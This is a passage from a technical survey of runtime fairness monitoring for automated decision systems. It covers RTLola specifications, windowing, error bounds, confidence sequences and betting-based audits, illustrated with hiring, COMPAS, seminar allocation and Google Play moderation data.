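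Another option is to leave a group out of the comparison until it has a minimum number of real samples. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) does this in its fairness checks for simulated hospital risk models, flagging groups that are too small instead of testing them. Without the flag, a group that the monitor never compared would look the same as one it had found to be treated fairly.

### Whole history or a window

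Suppose the hiring software has made 10,000 fair decisions per group when an update introduces a gap of 0.3. After m more decisions per group, the average gap over the whole history is 0.3m / (10,000 + m), which exceeds 0.1 only when m exceeds 5,000. Likewise, if the first 10,000 decisions per group had a gap of 0.3 and the vendor then repaired the software, the alarms would continue for another 20,000 fair decisions per group.

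With a window that holds the last 200 decisions per group, the new gap passes 0.1 after 67 decisions. But the window also adds noise, as the next table shows for a fair system that hires half of each group.

| What the monitor counts | Decisions per group until a new gap of 0.3 passes 0.1 | How often chance alone exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| last 100 per group | 34 | 14% |
| last 200 per group | 67 | 4% to 5% |
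| last 500 per group | 167 | 0.1% |
| whole history, 10,000 per group so far | 5,000 | practically never |

The 4% to 5% chance of a false alarm applies at every moment of the run. At ten decisions per group per day, a window of 200 covers 20 days, so a year contains 18 windows that don't overlap. This makes a false alarm within the year more likely than not.

RTLola measures windows in time, so a 30-day window might hold 600 decisions on one group and 20 on another. Most of the noise in a comparison of the two would come from the smaller group. The window should therefore be long enough to include sufficient decisions on the smallest group that matters. If that group has two applicants a day, a window needs to cover 100 days to include 200 decisions on it.

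A prior's influence fades when the estimate covers the whole history. It does not fade when the `prob` operator of Baumeister and colleagues combines the prior with a window, because old samples leave as fast as new ones arrive. With 200 samples per group in the window and a prior weight of 100, the monitor always reports two thirds of the observed gap. A stated threshold of 0.1 is therefore effectively 0.15, and a steady gap of 0.14 would usually go unreported for as long as the software ran. If the windows are reliably full, leaving out the prior and writing the intended threshold is clearer. A small prior weight is still useful when a window might be nearly empty.

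A monitor can also check both a window and the whole history. The window catches sudden changes, and the whole history catches small, steady gaps that are indistinguishable from noise in a window. With 10,000 samples per group and rates near 0.5, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.007, so an estimate of 0.12 is clearly above a threshold of 0.1.

Roy and colleagues combine short-term and long-term evidence in one number, using an established method called CUSUM. Their monitor computes the gap in successive windows of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total:

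new total = max(0, old total + gap − normal gap − allowance)

The normal gap is the average over the first eight windows, and the allowance is 0.005. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit. If the gap rises by 0.035 and stays there, each window adds 0.03 to the total (the rise minus the allowance), which reaches a limit of 0.3 after ten windows. A single noisy window raises the total only once, and the total then falls back. In RTLola this takes one output stream that reads its own previous value. The method detects changes, so it would not raise an alarm for a system that was unfair in the first eight windows and stayed equally unfair. It therefore has to run alongside a check of the gap itself.

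For every setting, Roy and colleagues report the delay before the monitor detects a real change and the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed. Either figure is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. For example, lowering the limit far enough catches every change immediately but makes false alarms more frequent.

### Comparing many groups

The hiring and COMPAS specifications compare the highest group rate with the lowest. With more groups, there are more chances for one of them to be unusually high and another unusually low. Suppose a system gives favourable decisions to half of every group and each group has 100 samples. The average difference between the highest and lowest rates is then:

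| Number of groups | Average difference by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.127 |
| 15 | 0.174 |

With six fair groups, the average difference is already above a threshold of 0.1, and the monitor would be in alarm about two thirds of the time. Reducing the average difference to 0.05 would take about 640 samples per group.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this problem affects all the common ways of summarising differences between groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups of equal size and computed six summary measures, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups, even when the simulated model was equally accurate for everyone. A monitor may therefore report a larger gap between 40 languages than between two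 sexes only because there are more languages.

Their remedy is to measure the variance of the group rates and subtract the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average of rate × (1 − rate) / samples

In the example with six fair groups, both terms are about 0.0025, so the result is close to zero. The correction can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected figures showed statistically significant variation in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups. After correcting for chance, they could no longer rule out zero variation.

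A monitor can compute the corrected variance from averages over instances, but it is harder to act on than a gap. If nine groups have the same rate and a tenth is 0.3 lower, the variance is 0.009. Two groups whose rates differ by 0.13 give the same variance. The variance is therefore better as a second condition in the trigger, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the largest gap exceeds ε and the corrected variance is clearly above zero.

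Merging or dropping small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that dropping them may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. A longer window for small groups keeps them in the analysis but delays alarms.

The threshold has to fit the group sizes. Roy and colleagues compute the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, assuming a rate of 0.3 and using the number of relevant cases in the smallest group. With 30 cases, that gap is 0.33, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 330 cases per group. In their simulation, age groups differed by 0.11 but the difference was never statistically significant, and they warn against reading this as evidence that the model was fair across ages.

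### Tuning on simulated seminars

Baumeister and colleagues recommend choosing κ and ε by simulation, and demonstrate this on a university that assigns students to seminars. Each scenario has 100 applicants, and the monitor checks demographic parity between women and men under four allocation rules:

- First Come First Served admits the earliest applicants.
- Randomize draws lots.
- Qualification admits the applicants with the best grades.
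- EqualGender tries to give both sexes the same admission rate by the end.

They report 2,000 scenarios for each rule. Wagenpfeil, who originally ran the experiment, reports 1,000, with 36 places in each. Both report 1,031 alarms for one of the settings, so they probably describe the same data.

The third column of the table shows the observed gap that would raise an alarm under each setting once 50 women and 50 men have received decisions, calculated as ε × (1 + κ/n).

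| κ | ε | Observed gap needed at the end | Alarms under EqualGender | Alarms under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 5 | Randomize: 1,309 |
| 54 | 0.12 | 0.25 | – | First Come First Served: 975 |
| 54 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 300 | First Come First Served: 1,979; Qualification: 3,808 |
| 54 | 0.085 | 0.18 | 1,031 | – |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 3,012 | Randomize: about 18,000 |

The counts rise steadily as the required gap falls. For a fixed number of applicants, κ and ε have much the same effect, so a writer can offset a change in one by adjusting the other.

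Baumeister and colleagues judge the settings by how much the number of alarms differs between rules. With κ = 80 the random rule causes 187 times as many alarms as EqualGender, and with κ = 30 only about six times as many. The larger ratio depends on a very small number of EqualGender alarms. Wagenpfeil reports five in the text, which would make the ratio 262. A ratio of exactly 187 would require seven.

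A high ratio is also a doubtful goal for a monitor. Randomize does not use gender, so women and men have the same chance of a place. The simulated grades and arrival times are random too, so none of the four rules favours either sex. Demographic parity compares probabilities, and by that definition practically all the alarms in the table are false. Their number is about what chance would produce. If 50 women and 50 men draw lots for 36 places, their admission rates differ by more than 0.21 in 2% to 3% of draws, and under Qualification the monitor raised 3.8 alarms per 100 decisions. EqualGender causes fewer alarms because it evens out chance differences in admission rates, which the other rules do not correct.

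One could object that an unequal result is unfair to the people affected even if it came from a lottery. Wagenpfeil seems to agree, having expected the random rule to be unfair in most scenarios. But this expectation then determined the settings, and a monitor tuned this way will give results that match whatever its designer already believed about the rules. Wagenpfeil rejected κ = 80 because the random rule raised too few alarms, and ε = 0.12 because First Come First Served raised too few, and settled on κ = 54 and ε = 0.1 as the most realistic.

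The comparison between rules also depends on how alarms are counted. The monitor raises an alarm at every decision while the gap stays over the threshold, so one long episode counts many times. Wagenpfeil also counted how often the gap crossed the threshold from below, which marks the start of an episode. These crossings made up almost a third of the alarms under EqualGender, but only about a sixth under the other rules. With κ = 54 and ε = 0.1, Qualification causes nearly 13 times as many alarms as EqualGender but only about six or seven times as many separate episodes.

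The hiring simulation is a better model for tuning than the seminars because it includes an unfair system. A useful test needs a fair system, to measure how often the monitor raises a false alarm, and an unfair one with a known gap, to measure how long the monitor takes to detect the gap. Both should have the group sizes, base rates and waiting times expected in practice, because these details greatly affect the results. When Wagenpfeil had the simulated university announce its decisions in batches of 20, EqualGender caused fewer than a third as many alarms under the same rule and settings. Wagenpfeil also had to lower κ to 42 for conditional statistical parity, where each seminar has fewer applicants.

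Even a careful simulation may not identify the right settings. Roy and colleagues tested their CUSUM monitor on 16 simulated diseases, with three randomly generated patient populations for each. At their reference setting, it raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real changes. These errors depended much more on the population than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one population did not carry over to another. All the populations came from the same generator, and a real hospital's patients would differ from them far more than they differed from each other. Anyone who tunes a monitor this way should at least test the chosen settings on fresh simulated data.

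Simulation also can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. That is a legal or ethical decision, and ε should reflect it. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, the writer can increase κ or lengthen the window. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.12 would also reduce the alarms, but the monitor would then permanently allow gaps that somebody had already decided were too large.

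## What an alarm, or silence, proves

Suppose a hiring monitor has counted 1,000 decisions in each of two groups. The software hired 50% of group A and 35% of group B, the threshold is 0.1, and the alarm goes off. It might support any of three claims:

- The software has hired the two groups at different rates. This is arithmetic, and it is certain if the log is right.
- The software's underlying rates differ, so the gap isn't just luck. This is an inference from a sample.
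- The rates will go on differing. This is a prediction.

The coin model of Cano and colleagues separates the first two claims and also covers the third, the value to expect after a chosen number of further tosses. Only the share of heads so far requires no assumptions about the coins.

Baumeister and colleagues write that monitors can raise awareness "once they are sufficiently sure of unfair behavior", but their published specifications do not compute that certainty. They compare an estimate with ε without an error bound, and the newer `prob` operators also return a single number. An alarm therefore supports only the claim about past decisions. Even for that claim, the reader should first remove the prior's imaginary samples from the counts, because they can shift the gap. Silence means only that the estimated gap has stayed within ε.

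### How far off the observed gap can be

Hoeffding's inequality turns a count into an error bound. If n results are independent and each is yes or no, the observed rate lies within a margin m of the underlying rate, except with probability δ at most:

m = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the monitor can allow 2.5% for each group. With n = 1,000, ln(2/0.025) is 4.38 and m is 0.047. The two rates may be off in opposite directions, so the margin for the gap is the sum of their margins, about 0.09. The underlying gap in the example is then between 0.06 and 0.24. The software probably favours group A, but perhaps by less than the threshold.

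This bound is cautious. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger and colleagues point out that a tighter one is available when the groups' results are independent of each other. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference itself gives

m = √( ln(2/δ) / 2 × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

which is 0.06 here instead of 0.09.

### The price of checking all the time

Both margins hold for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A monitor checks continually and raises an alarm whenever the gap happens to look large, which makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst runs a 5% significance test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and there is no real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

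In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger and colleagues define two guarantees that make the distinction exact. Write I(t) for the interval that the monitor reports at time t. The monitor is pointwise sound if

for every t: P( true value is in I(t) ) ≥ 1 − δ

and uniformly sound if

P( for every t: true value is in I(t) ) ≥ 1 − δ

A pointwise sound monitor may be wrong at 5% of moments in every run, whereas a uniformly sound monitor is right at every moment in 95% of runs. Statisticians call the uniformly sound monitor's intervals a confidence sequence. These intervals remain valid at the moment of an alarm, regardless of what determines when the alarm occurs.

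Henzinger and colleagues show the difference with a fair coin and Hoeffding intervals. The interval at each toss is correct with probability at least 95%, but the probability that every interval in an endless run is correct is zero. Their proof that an error is certain applies only beyond about e⁴⁰ tosses, an 18-digit number that no real monitor will reach. The risk of at least one wrong interval builds up much sooner, as the ten batches show.

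The simplest repair is a union bound, which divides the permitted error among all the checks. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so a monitor can allow an error of 6δ/(π²n²) when a group's count reaches n, and the allowances for all counts add up to δ. The margin for one group becomes

m = √( ln( π²n² / (3δ) ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 samples per group and a total error of 5%, this gives a margin of 0.097 for each group and about 0.19 for the gap, twice the margin for a single check.

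Henzinger and colleagues use a newer method called stitching, which controls the error once for each of a series of ever longer stretches of the run. Cano and colleagues give the formula for yes-or-no results:

m = √( 1.1 × ( 2 ln(π ln(n) / √6) + ln(2/δ) ) / n )

The table gives the margin for the gap, again with a total error of 5%. The column for daily checks divides that 5% equally among 365 checks.

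| Samples per group | One planned check | Daily checks for a year | All times, union bound | All times, stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

With these formulas, stitching gives a tighter bound than the union bound only once each group has about 1,500 samples. For many users, the column for daily checks is probably the most useful. It gives tighter bounds than a guarantee for all time, and it also works for a sliding window, whose sample size never grows. The guarantee ends after a year, and the user then has to start a new one.

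These margins change what alarms and silence mean. With 1,000 samples per group and ε = 0.1, the results are:

| Observed gap | Plain trigger | Conclusion from one planned check | Conclusion valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | silent | gap is within the threshold | undecided |
| 0.05 | silent | undecided | undecided |
| 0.15 | alarm | some gap exists | undecided |
| 0.20 | alarm | gap exceeds the threshold | some gap exists |
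| 0.30 | alarm | gap exceeds the threshold | gap exceeds the threshold |

Silence is especially weak evidence of fairness, because even if the observed gap is exactly zero, a monitor whose guarantee holds at all times needs about 4,000 samples per group to rule out a gap above 0.1. A useful monitor therefore reports whether the gap is above the threshold, within it, or not yet known.

### What the COMPAS alarm proved

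When the COMPAS alarm went off, the monitor had counted only about 115 Black and 95 white defendants who did not re-offend, according to the earlier reconstruction from ProPublica's figures. The two groups' false positive rates differed by 0.22. Separate Hoeffding bounds give a margin of 0.29 for a single check, so they don't rule out a gap of zero. The tighter formula gives 0.19, which rules out zero but not a gap below the threshold. At that point the alarm was a good reason to look more closely, but only weak evidence that COMPAS exceeded the threshold.

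If cases had kept arriving at the same rate and with the same gap, the union bound would have ruled out a gap of zero after about seven months. After all 455 days of cases, with 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants, its lower limit for the gap would be about 0.06. A single planned check of the same data has a margin of only 0.07, which puts the gap clearly above 0.1. One analysis of the finished dataset can therefore support a stronger conclusion than continuous monitoring, but a monitor may stop and report at any time.

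### Computing the bound in RTLola

RTLola could compute these margins, because they depend only on constants and on the number of samples. For a single planned check with two groups, the writer can replace the usual condition, gap > 0.1, with a pair of conditions:

gap > 0.1 and (gap − 0.1)² > 1.844 × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

The constant is ln(2/0.05)/2. Squaring both sides removes the square root, so the monitor needs nothing beyond ordinary arithmetic.

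The union bound contains the logarithm of n, which changes with every sample. A specification can avoid computing logarithms by keeping the running sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n instead. This sum is always a little larger than ln(n), so the margin stays valid and becomes only slightly wider:

```
output n(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when group == g with n(g).last(or: 0.0) + 1.0

output h(g)
  spawn with group
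  eval when group == g with h(g).last(or: 0.0) + 1.0 / n(g)

output margin_sq(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when group == g with (h(g) + 2.44) / n(g)
```

The number 2.44 is half of ln(π²/(3 × 0.025)), and `margin_sq(g)` is the square of the group's margin. The alarm is justified at any time if the gap exceeds 0.1 and (gap − 0.1)² exceeds twice the sum of the two groups' `margin_sq` values. With 1,000 samples per group, this gives a margin of 0.20 instead of 0.19.

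The counters must start at zero. In the COMPAS specification they start at 100 re-offenders, so a margin computed from them would include people who were never observed. The `prob` operator of Baumeister and colleagues doesn't return the number of samples behind its estimate, so the specification writer has to count them separately. Choosing a different formula also can't correct for a bad division into trials.

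### Bounds for separate decisions

Other monitors have had error bounds from the start. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, let programmers write a fairness condition directly above a Python function. For a hiring function with result `r` and minority status `s`, the four-fifths rule looks like this:

```
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.8)
```

Each time the program calls the function, the added code updates a running sum for each probability in the condition. A concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, gives an interval for each probability, and interval arithmetic combines these intervals. If the software has hired 40% of 1,000 minority applicants and 50% of 1,000 others, the intervals for a single check are about 35% to 45% and 45% to 55%. The ratio is then between 0.65 and 0.99, so the data don't yet show whether the function satisfies the rule.

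The method assumes that applicants arrive independently from one fixed population, which need not be known. It also needs access to the program, which lets the runtime stop the function when it detects a violation. *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) presents AVOIR, a system that reduces the number of observations such monitoring needs.

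Interval arithmetic becomes wasteful in long formulas, because every part gets its own share of the permitted error and the monitor adds up all the worst cases. Henzinger and colleagues avoid much of this for systems they can model as a Markov chain. In their lending example, the chain moves from the start to an applicant's group, then to the bank's decision and, if the bank grants the loan, to repayment or default. The monitor observes every state but isn't given the probabilities of these steps.

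The user writes the property as a probabilistic specification expression, which is a formula built from step probabilities. With ρ(j | i) for the probability that state j follows state i, demographic parity is

ρ(loan | A) − ρ(loan | B)

Each visit to a state gives one yes-or-no sample of whether the chain moves to a given state next. In the run 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the chain visits state 1 three times and moves to state 2 after the first and third visits, so the samples for ρ(2 | 1) are 1, 0, 1. To compare groups A and B, the monitor pairs the first applicant from each group, then the second from each, and so on. Each pair gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1. The average of these differences estimates the whole formula, and one application of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. For a product of probabilities from the same state, the monitor uses a different visit for each factor so that the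 samples stay independent.

With 1,000 applicants per group, pairing reduces the single-check margin from 0.094 to 0.086, and the reduction is larger for longer formulas. But pairing wastes data when the groups differ in size. With 1,000 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, there are only 100 pairs, so the margin is 0.27, compared with 0.19 for separate intervals.

The method requires that step probabilities stay fixed and that the chain keeps returning to every state. In three simulated lending and admissions scenarios, the 95% intervals were centred on the true values, and an update took 13 to 54 microseconds on average. These experiments used only pointwise sound monitors.

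When some of the state is hidden, the guarantees require many more observations, and the monitor also needs the limit on the mixing time described earlier. Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a lending system with 171 hidden states, using a conservative mixing-time limit of about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculate that narrowing the margin for demographic parity to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations. A bank with a million applications a day would need more than 2,700 years to collect that many.

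Much of the margin's width comes from the cautious limit on the mixing time. In a smaller example, lowering the limit from 205 steps to 7.5 makes the basic margin about five times narrower. But nobody knows the mixing time for a real bank, and a limit that is too low would make the guarantee false.

### Betting against fairness

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to repeated checking. An imaginary sceptic starts with one dollar and bets that the system is unfair. If the system treats the groups equally, the sceptic can't expect to gain, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness.

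At each step the monitor takes one decision from each group and updates the sceptic's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the sceptic must choose before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.5, wealth grows by half when the company hires the applicant from A and rejects the one from B. It halves in the opposite case and stays the same if both get the same answer. Under equal hiring rates, the two mixed results are equally likely, so wealth stays the same on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check wealth after every pair and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the entire run.

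The unfair company from the earlier simulation hires 50% of men and 20% of women. In ten typical pairs, only the man is hired in four and only the woman in one, so the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1.5⁴ × 0.5, or about 2.5. It reaches 20 after about 32 pairs. If the sceptic doesn't know which group is worse off, they can bet half the money on each possibility, and the alarm comes after about 40 pairs. The union bound needs about 370 decisions per group to rule out a gap of zero for this company.

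A fixed bet of 0.5 is too large for small gaps. If the rates are 50% and 45%, the sceptic's wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the system is unfair. Chugg and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that starts with no bet and adjusts λ based on the results so far. The algorithm needs some pairs to find a good bet, but it is certain to detect any fixed difference eventually. In their simulations with equal rates, wealth stayed around 1 and the test never raised an alarm.

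With enough data, the test will reject a system whose gap is only 0.01, which can be a drawback. Chugg and colleagues extend the method to allow gaps up to a tolerance such as ε. One way to do this is to subtract ε from each difference before betting on it. For the same company with ε = 0.1, the test needs about 86 pairs with a bet of 0.5 in each direction, while the union bound needs about 930 decisions per group.

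They also describe a last step for an audit that runs out of data. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the system if wealth is at least 20 × U. A final wealth of 8 would therefore give a 40% chance of rejection. The step is valid only once, so a monitor that will keep running shouldn't use it, and an organisation accused of discrimination might reasonably object to a result that depends on a random draw.

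*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests a system one case at a time against a tolerance, but it draws the cases from a fixed pool of test inputs instead of live decisions. If the auditor can see scores as well as final decisions, tests on the scores are only a proxy for tests on the decisions.

### Where RTLola can express more

These methods require self-contained samples, such as a group and a decision. A COMPAS log doesn't provide them in that form, because nearly 12,000 screenings may arrive between a defendant's screening and day 730, and the defendant's re-offence may be anywhere among them.

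Albarghouthi and Vinitsky attach a condition to a function that refers to the function's inputs and result, so the condition can't include a re-offence months later. The language for partly hidden chains can examine a stretch of consecutive events, but its margin grows in proportion to the stretch's length and would be useless at 12,000 events. These languages also count steps instead of days, whereas RTLola can measure a 730-day period, average over the last 30 days, or raise an alarm because no data have arrived.

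Baumeister and colleagues likewise say that probabilistic specification expressions may need someone to preprocess the events first. RTLola can do this itself, using per-person streams to turn the log into completed cases, which any of the bounds above can then use as samples. For example, a single output stream can compute the sceptic's wealth once another stream has formed the pairs. RTLola can therefore express error bounds, although the published specifications don't include them.

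But RTLola's expressiveness doesn't guarantee that the assumptions hold. A sliding window follows changes in the hiring rate, but a Hoeffding interval for that window applies only to the average rate within it, which may differ from the rate on the last day.

### When decisions change the population

The intervals so far mostly concern a system that stays the same, but lending can change the borrowers. If a bank lends to people who are likely to default, their credit scores fall, and the next applicants from that group look worse. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger and colleagues monitor the difference between two groups' average credit scores as the bank's decisions change those scores.

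The monitor needs a change function, which gives the effect of each event on the average. In the lending example, a repaid loan raises one person's score by one point, so it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. A default lowers the average by the same amount, except at the ends of the scale. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each observation, averages the results to estimate the starting value, and adds the total change back.

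Suppose a coin's probability of heads rises by 0.01 after every head and falls by 0.01 after every tail. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the total change is +0.20. Suppose also that the accumulated change averaged +0.10 over the run. The estimated starting probability is then 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the estimated current probability is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The plain average is 0.60, which was correct only around the middle of the run.

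The samples depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. Henzinger and colleagues use a related inequality for sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything before it. The resulting intervals are pointwise but not uniformly sound. In simulations, the monitor followed the true difference closely and took about 3 microseconds per update. It also showed that a profit-maximising bank could become fairer over time, by this measure, than one that enforced equal opportunity in each decision.

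The change function is a demanding requirement because it must specify exactly how repayment affects a credit score. The monitor doesn't need the bank's policy or a prediction of who will repay. Suppose the change function lowers a score by one point after a default, when the true drop is two. After 500 defaults spread evenly over the run in a group of 1,000, the monitor's estimate of the average score is about a quarter of a point too high. More data narrow the interval around this wrong value. For COMPAS, nobody knows how a HIGH score changes the next defendants.

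The betting test requires less information but supports a weaker conclusion. Its bets stay fair even if both groups' rates change, as long as the two rates are equal at every step. An alarm is therefore evidence that the rates were unequal at some point, but it doesn't show that they are unequal now.

### Why no log settles the future

Predicting the long-run rate is impossible without some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues show this with one coin that lands tails for the first k tosses and heads on every toss after that, and another that always lands tails. A log of a million tails could come from the second coin, whose long-run share of heads is zero, or from a coin that switches at toss 1,000,001, whose long-run share is 100%.

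The interval the monitor reports after those million tails must contain both 0 and 1 to be correct in both cases. A monitor that always reports "between 0% and 100%" is sound, but the argument rules out one that is both sound and useful. The same argument applies to fairness, because a vendor could install an update tomorrow that rejects everyone in group B, and no record of fair decisions can exclude this.

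A long-run rate may not even exist. Henzinger and colleagues give a sequence of alternating blocks of zeros and ones, each twice as long as the one before. Its running average swings between one third and two thirds forever. A company that switched between two versions of its software on the same schedule would have no long-run hiring rate.

If we assume that the underlying rate is fixed, an interval for the past rate is also an interval for the future rate. Weaker assumptions can be enough for a limited prediction. For example, if the log records the software's version number, a specification can keep separate counts for each version, and the prediction can cover only the current one. That prediction still assumes that the applicants stay much the same.

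### What group rates never show

Group rates don't show what caused a gap, as Hardt and colleagues demonstrated with two systems that had identical statistics. More data only make the size of the gap more certain. Finding the cause requires other information, such as the model's inputs or an experiment that changes only the applicant's group.

Group rates also don't identify the people affected. In ProPublica's data, about 810 Black defendants who did not re-offend had a higher-risk score. If Black defendants had had the same false positive rate as white defendants, about 400 fewer would have received such a score, but the rates don't show which of the 810 they would have been.

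Equal rates can also hide unfairness to individuals. A company that hires by tossing a coin satisfies demographic parity, but it may hire one of two applicants with identical qualifications and reject the other. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky can express the condition that fewer than 10% of pairs of similar applicants receive different decisions. To check it, the monitor has to store every application and compare each new one with all the earlier ones, which adds up to nearly 50 million comparisons after 10,000 decisions. Somebody also has to define "similar", and the log must contain the applicants' qualifications. Because the condition only limits a rate over pairs, a system that passes may still have treated a particular applicant unfairly.

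## Running the monitor on live data: speed, data feeds and privacy

Group rates take little computation to update. When a decision arrives, the monitor adds to a few counts and divides, so the work per decision does not grow as decisions accumulate.

### RTLola against two databases

Databases can also compute group rates, so Baumeister and colleagues tested whether RTLola is faster. They simulated university seminar applications and fed the events one at a time to an RTLola monitor and two databases, SQLite and RisingWave. Each database stored the events and used an SQL query that returned true or false, like a trigger. SQLite, a small general-purpose database, served as the naive baseline. RisingWave is a streaming database, which updates only the parts of a query's result that a new event changes. All three programs ran on a four-core 2.3 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory, and each reported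 time is the average over ten scenarios of the same size.

RTLola was the fastest, and RisingWave was faster than SQLite on all but the smallest inputs. The differences were larger for conditional statistical parity than for demographic parity. The experiment for conditional statistical parity stopped at 500 applicants because SQLite already took more than 100 seconds.

Incremental updating explains much of this. If a query rereads every stored row after each new applicant, 500 applicants cause about 125,000 row reads and 5,000 cause 12.5 million. Ten times the data therefore takes a hundred times the work, compared with ten times for a monitor that keeps counters. But SQLite can normally read 125,000 rows in well under a second, so most of the 100 seconds probably went on other work, such as joining tables or saving each update to disk. RisingWave also updates incrementally but was still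 slower than RTLola, most likely because a full database does more work per update. A programmer could keep the counts in a small SQLite table instead of rerunning the query, but the experiment doesn't show how that would compare.

Baumeister and colleagues argue that speed matters most for systems deployed at a large scale, and give COMPAS as an example. Broward County scored 18,610 people in two years, or about 25 a day. SQLite took 100 seconds for 500 applicants. If its time per applicant grows in proportion to the number already stored, it would need about 15 seconds per person by the end of the two years, or six to seven minutes of computing a day. Any of the three programs could monitor one county. Speed does matter for an online platform that makes millions of decisions a day, but a test with a few hundred simulated applicants is weak evidence of performance at that size.

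RTLola can also be slower than a database. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* reports a test in which a monitor found the power-line pole nearest to a drone 190 times in a row. With 10,000 poles, plain RTLola took 0.9 seconds and SQLite took 1.0. With 100,000 poles, RTLola took 24.4 seconds and SQLite took 11.6. A database built for maps took 4 milliseconds. The RTLola version kept one instance per pole and recomputed every distance whenever the drone moved, so it had no running total to update.

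In a fairness specification, the counters for each group take little computation at any scale. The per-person streams in the 2025 COMPAS specification take more as the number of people grows, because the monitor updates every open defendant's calendar each midnight. This is manageable with 18,000 defendants, but updating a billion posts the same way would be a problem.

### FairMon: plugins, plots and filters

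FairMon, the graphical tool that Baumeister and colleagues published in 2026, combines a specification editor, a settings page for data sources and a panel of live plots. Input plugins turn outside data into RTLola's input streams. FairMon comes with two, one for CSV tables and one for an EU database of content moderation decisions. A company with its own event format would have to convert its data or write a plugin. Users also have to build FairMon from source, although Baumeister and colleagues say they are working on a version that is easier to install.

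Annotations in the specification control the plots:

```
#[plot]
#[threshold="0.1"]
output gap @Global(1d) := highest - lowest

#[plot="gap"]
trigger gap > 0.1
```

The first annotation draws the stream as a line, the second adds a dashed line at 0.1, and the last marks each alarm in the same plot with a red vertical bar. All instances of a parameterised stream can share a plot, so a user can see which group's rate is changing. Keeping these settings in the specification is meant to keep the plots consistent with it. However, the threshold appears in both the trigger and the annotation, so someone who lowers it to 0.08 only in the trigger will see alarms while the curve is still below the dashed line.

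Downloading data can take much longer than computing rates. In a test with records from 26 November 2025, FairMon took 6,663 seconds, almost two hours, to load 5.5 million records in pages of 1,000. A subset of 378,449 Instagram records took 485 seconds. (The paper's main text describes all 5.5 million as Instagram records, but its table labels them only as one day's records.) The server took an average of 0.93 seconds per page, or about 5,100 seconds in total. Most of the remaining time was probably spent waiting, because FairMon pauses when it reaches the database's quota. At this speed, a monitor can keep up with each day's records, but loading a month of records without a filter would take more than two days.

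The saving comes from filters that the server applies before sending data. Users set them by hand, separately from the specification, and a badly chosen filter can change the result. Filtering by platform or date is safe for a comparison within that platform or period, but filtering by the outcome that the specification measures is unsafe. For example, if the specification computes the share of automated decisions and the filter keeps only automated ones, every group's rate is 100%.

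### Content moderation on Google Play

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give a reason whenever they restrict a user's content and to send that reason to a public database. Each record includes the platform, the language of the content and whether software made the decision. Outsiders can therefore use the database to monitor a large decision system without the operator's help, which is rarely possible.

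Baumeister and colleagues plotted the daily share of Google Play's December 2025 decisions that were automated, for three languages. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%.

A demographic parity trigger with a threshold of 0.1 would have gone off on many weekdays, but it is much less clear that anyone was treated unfairly. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a favourable decision, and automation is not clearly favourable or unfavourable. The German speakers were better off if people judge difficult cases better than software does, but they may have been worse off if people are slower or less consistent. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the platform may have too few moderators fluent in some languages and so relies too heavily on software.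 That could explain the Italian figure but is unlikely to explain the English one.

The weekend pattern probably reflects working hours. Suppose software makes 100 decisions on German content every day, and staff make another 30 on weekdays. The automated share is then 77% on weekdays and 100% at weekends, although the software does the same work every day. If the difficult cases wait until Monday, the weekend delays those decisions but may not change them.

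Measuring delays would help to test this, and the paper includes a specification for it. As printed, though, the specification measures the reporting delay, from the date a restriction took effect to the date the platform filed the record. To find out whether German content waits longer at weekends, it would have to start from the date somebody posted or reported the content.

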